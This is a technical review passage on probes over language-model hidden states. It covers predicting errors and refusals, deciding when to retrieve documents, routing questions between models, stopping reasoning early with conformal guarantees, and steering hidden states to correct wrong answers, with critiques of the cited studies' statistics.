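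A probe can also predict when the model itself will decline. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained probes on the last prompt token to do this. The probes made confident predictions for more than 15% and 44% of cases on two sets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions, and for 83% on a set of harmful and harmless requests. More than 90% of these predictions were right. Such a probe saves the time it takes to write a refusal, but it doesn't catch errors the model would make confidently. When Ashok and May trained probes to predict wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, the results were close to chance.

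### Retrieving documents

Looking something up can turn a wrong answer into a right one, but irrelevant or conflicting documents can do the opposite. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) therefore recommends retrieval when it removes more uncertainty than it adds. Sah and colleagues express the decision as a cost rule. The system should retrieve when

E[Y₁ − Y₀] > λC,

where Y₁ and Y₀ are the quality of the answer with and without retrieval, C is the cost of retrieval, and λ is the weight given to that cost. A high error risk isn't enough to satisfy this rule, because the documents may not contain the answer.

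*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk et al., 2025) compared 35 ways of deciding when to retrieve, using Llama 3.1 8B and 500 questions from each of six datasets. One of the better methods has the model write an answer, then retrieves if the highest token entropy in that answer is above a threshold. The table gives the share of answers that contained the reference answer.

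| Dataset | Never retrieve | Always retrieve | Retrieve if entropy is high | How often it retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.6% | 61.0% | 65.0% | 22% |
| Natural Questions | 44.6% | 49.6% | 50.6% | 73% |
| SQuAD | 17.6% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 28.6% | 41.0% | 41.4% | 99% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 31.8% | 37.4% | 37.6% | 95% |
| MuSiQue | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 100% |

Selective retrieval helps mainly on TriviaQA, where the model already knows most of the answers and retrieved documents often make its answers worse. On the four hardest datasets, the method retrieves almost every time, so it gives nearly the same results as always retrieving but calls the model about twice per question instead of once. A score computed from the question alone would avoid the first call. Miftakhova and Zaytsev propose this use for their probe but don't test it.

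One method in the comparison, AdaptiveRAG, uses a separate model to decide from the question's wording alone whether to retrieve documents. Its AUROC for predicting whether Llama would answer correctly without documents was 0.49 on TriviaQA and 0.71 on 2WikiMultihopQA. Ranking questions better than other methods doesn't guarantee more correct answers. SeaKR, which monitors the model's internal states, had the highest AUROC on Natural Questions among the main methods, 0.64, but only 40.6% of its final answers were right, fewer than with no retrieval. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues applied the decision rules to datasets they hadn't been trained on, the rules tended to retrieve more often, and the loss in answer quality was usually under 4%.

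Sah and colleagues tested newer models on the same six benchmarks. Their system retrieved documents if the model's stated confidence was below the threshold and otherwise kept the provisional answer. It scored 0.483 for word overlap with the reference answers (F1), compared with 0.467 for always retrieving and 0.401 for never retrieving. It used 20.4% fewer passages than always retrieving but 28.2% more tokens, because it generated a provisional answer to every question.

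The gain of 0.016 over always retrieving may have little to do with choosing the right questions to retrieve for. GPT-5.5 gained 0.016 on average even though it retrieved for at least 95.8% of the questions in every dataset. On 2WikiMultihopQA it retrieved for every question and still scored 0.015 higher than the always-retrieve system, so that difference must have had another cause, such as random variation between runs. After correction for multiple tests, the selective system was significantly better in only two of 18 combinations of model and dataset, and significantly worse in one.

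Predicting the benefit of retrieval directly may work better than predicting errors. *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (Dado, Carmel and Kurland, 2026) measured how well several predictors correlate with the improvement from retrieved documents. Statistics about the question's words, such as how rare they are, had correlations between −0.08 and 0.14. A predictor with two adapters, which reads the hidden states for the question alone and for the question with the retrieved passages, reached 0.35 to 0.61. A predictor that compared the finished answers with and without retrieval reached 0.45 to 0.89.

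Using these predictors to decide when to retrieve gave better answers than always retrieving. But the hidden-state predictor needs the retrieved passages, so the search still has to run, and the predictor saves only the time spent writing answers. Dado and colleagues call predictions made before retrieval entirely ineffective, but the ones they tested used only word statistics. A probe on the question's hidden states might do better.

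### Sending the question to another model

A router chooses which of several models should answer. Lugoloobi and colleagues train a probe for each model and pick the one with the highest value of

p̂ − λĉ,

where p̂ is the predicted chance of success, ĉ is the model's average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ is again the weight given to cost. Suppose a small model has a 70% chance of success and a cost of 0.1, and a large one has a 90% chance and a cost of 1. With λ = 0.1, the large model wins by 0.80 to 0.69. With λ = 0.3, the small one wins by 0.67 to 0.60. The rule needs calibrated probabilities, because it compares scores from different probes.

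On MATH, their router matched the 92% accuracy of the best option, GPT-OSS-20B at high effort, at about 70% lower cost. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, it matched the best option's 93.3% with a reported saving of 37%, though the reported costs of $1.15 and $1.75 imply 34%. These figures are points on a curve that the researchers traced by varying λ, and a working system would have to choose λ in advance. On GSM8K, the small Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 94.5% of the problems for $0.34, while GPT-OSS-20B at high effort solved 94.4% for $2.40, so the best policy there is to send every question to the small model, which requires no probe.

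A router can use an open model's hidden states when a commercial model's are unavailable. In *LLM Router*, Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026) trained one network on open models' hidden states to predict whether each model in a group would answer correctly. Running the prompt through the open model added 0.76% to the cost. The table compares the router with the best single model and with an ideal router, which picks a model that answered correctly whenever there is one.

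| Group of models | Best single model | Hidden-state router | Best text-based router | Ideal router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 large models | 65.4% | 76.3% | 73.7% | 89.3% |
| 20 small models | 71.2% | 75.4% | 74.0% | 92.0% |
| 9 models of mixed size | 82.2% | 83.4% | 83.3% | 89.4% |

For the large models, the router closes 46% of the gap to the ideal and costs 74% less than the most expensive model. The mixed group includes Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All nine models answered more than half of its questions correctly, so there is less to gain from routing. The hidden states improve on the text by only 0.1 points. No real router could reach the ideal, because when 11 models answer, one may be right by luck, and no forecast could identify which one.

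Open models sometimes predicted another model's success better than that model's own hidden states did. This agrees with the evidence that question-only probes rely mostly on information that models share.

Varshney and colleagues also tested routers on questions unlike those in the training data. A router trained on science and engineering questions lost only 0.74 points of accuracy on the humanities and social sciences. When they removed Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark, from the training data and tested on it, accuracy fell by 11.43 points. The average AUROC was still 0.64, compared with at most 0.55 for the text-based routers. A threshold or λ chosen on ordinary questions may therefore fail on much harder ones, even if the ranking is still somewhat useful.

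### Stopping early with a statistical guarantee

Ashok and May use a probe to decide when to skip the model's written reasoning. For a classification task, such as deciding whether a review is positive, the probe predicts the answer the model would give after reasoning. If the probe's confidence is above a threshold, the system returns that answer immediately. Otherwise, the model writes out its reasoning.

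The threshold is the lowest confidence at which at least 90% of the probe's accepted predictions match the model's eventual answers on held-out questions. Across 27 datasets, using this threshold cut computation for Llama 3.1 8B by 65% on average and never lowered accuracy by more than 1.4 points. Average accuracy rose slightly, partly because the probe tended to mispredict the model's answer on questions the model would have got wrong anyway.

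Ashok and May base their guarantee on conformal prediction, a method that uses held-out errors to limit the error rate on new cases. It requires the held-out and new questions to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. A new topic or group of users can break this condition. For multiple-choice and sentiment tasks, Ashok and May also tested probes on datasets absent from training. The system stopped early more often, which raised the average saving to 81%, but it also made more mistakes, with an average accuracy loss of 2.3 points.

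Their rule for choosing the threshold is also weaker than the theorem they cite. The theorem takes a quantile of the held-out scores and corrects for sample size. Their rule takes the lowest threshold that passes, which favours one that passed by luck. If 90 of 100 accepted predictions were right, the true rate could easily be 85%. In another of their tests, which predicted whether an answer would follow a required format, agreement fell to 84% on one dataset. Requiring agreement to exceed 90% by some margin on the held-out questions would make the rule safer.

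The guarantee covers whether the probe's prediction matches the model's eventual answer, not whether that answer is true. A probe could predict the model's wrong answers perfectly and still pass the test.

### Can the warning also correct the error?

If a direction in the hidden states separates right answers from wrong ones, moving a state along it might make the model answer correctly. Two studies that changed hidden states before the answer began reached opposite results.

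In FactCheckmate, a system built by Alnuhait and colleagues, a classifier first scores the prompt. If the score is 0.3 or lower, a second trained network shifts the last prompt token's hidden state towards states associated with reference answers. They report that outputs were 34.4% more factual on average. GPT-4o judged whether the adjusted or original answer to each question from Natural Questions was more factual, and this figure is the difference between the two win rates. For example, if GPT-4o preferred the adjusted answer in 60% of cases and the original in 25.6%, the difference would be 34.4 points. The error rate could have fallen by much less, since an answer can be more factual than the other and still be wrong.

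Roy and colleagues instead computed one difference-of-averages direction per model. They added it to the state at the end of the prompt, at the probe's best layer, using six strengths, some positive and some negative. No originally wrong TriviaQA answer became an exact match in any of the seven models at any strength.

| | Alnuhait and colleagues | Roy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the hidden state | Computed by a trained network for each prompt | The same direction for every prompt |
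| Applied to | Prompts with a low score | Questions answered wrongly |
| Measure of success | GPT-4o prefers the new answer | New answer matches the reference |
| Result | 34.4-point difference in win rates | 0% corrected |

Both results can be right. A network that computes a different change for each prompt can push one question towards "polar bear" and another towards "United Kingdom", but a single direction can't supply either fact. The direction may mostly represent familiarity, and strengthening a familiarity signal can make a model invent an answer instead of declining. The measures also differ. GPT-4o could prefer an improved answer that still doesn't match the reference, but Roy and colleagues would count it as uncorrected.

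Still, a result of exactly zero is surprising. The seven models together gave about 2,400 wrong answers, and the correction rate stayed at zero even when the models sampled their answers, which should turn a few wrong answers into right ones by chance. Steering may have damaged the text or left the answers unchanged, and counting how many answers changed would help show which. Simhi and colleagues had some success with a similar shift, mainly on facts their models had learned. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that interventions at several layers or tokens might work, and they advise combining warnings with retrieval or refusal.

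Longer answers offer more chances to intervene. In *HALLUCANA*, Li, Dayanik and colleagues (2025) use a model's hidden states to detect and correct errors both before and while it writes a biography. They report up to 2.5 times better quality with less than a sixth of the computation.

An evaluation of any correction method must also count the correct answers it ruins. Suppose a method fixes 20% of the flagged errors and ruins 10% of the flagged correct answers. For the model with 300 errors, it would fix 36 answers and ruin 14. For the model with 50 errors, it would fix 6 and ruin 19, so the system would be more accurate without it.
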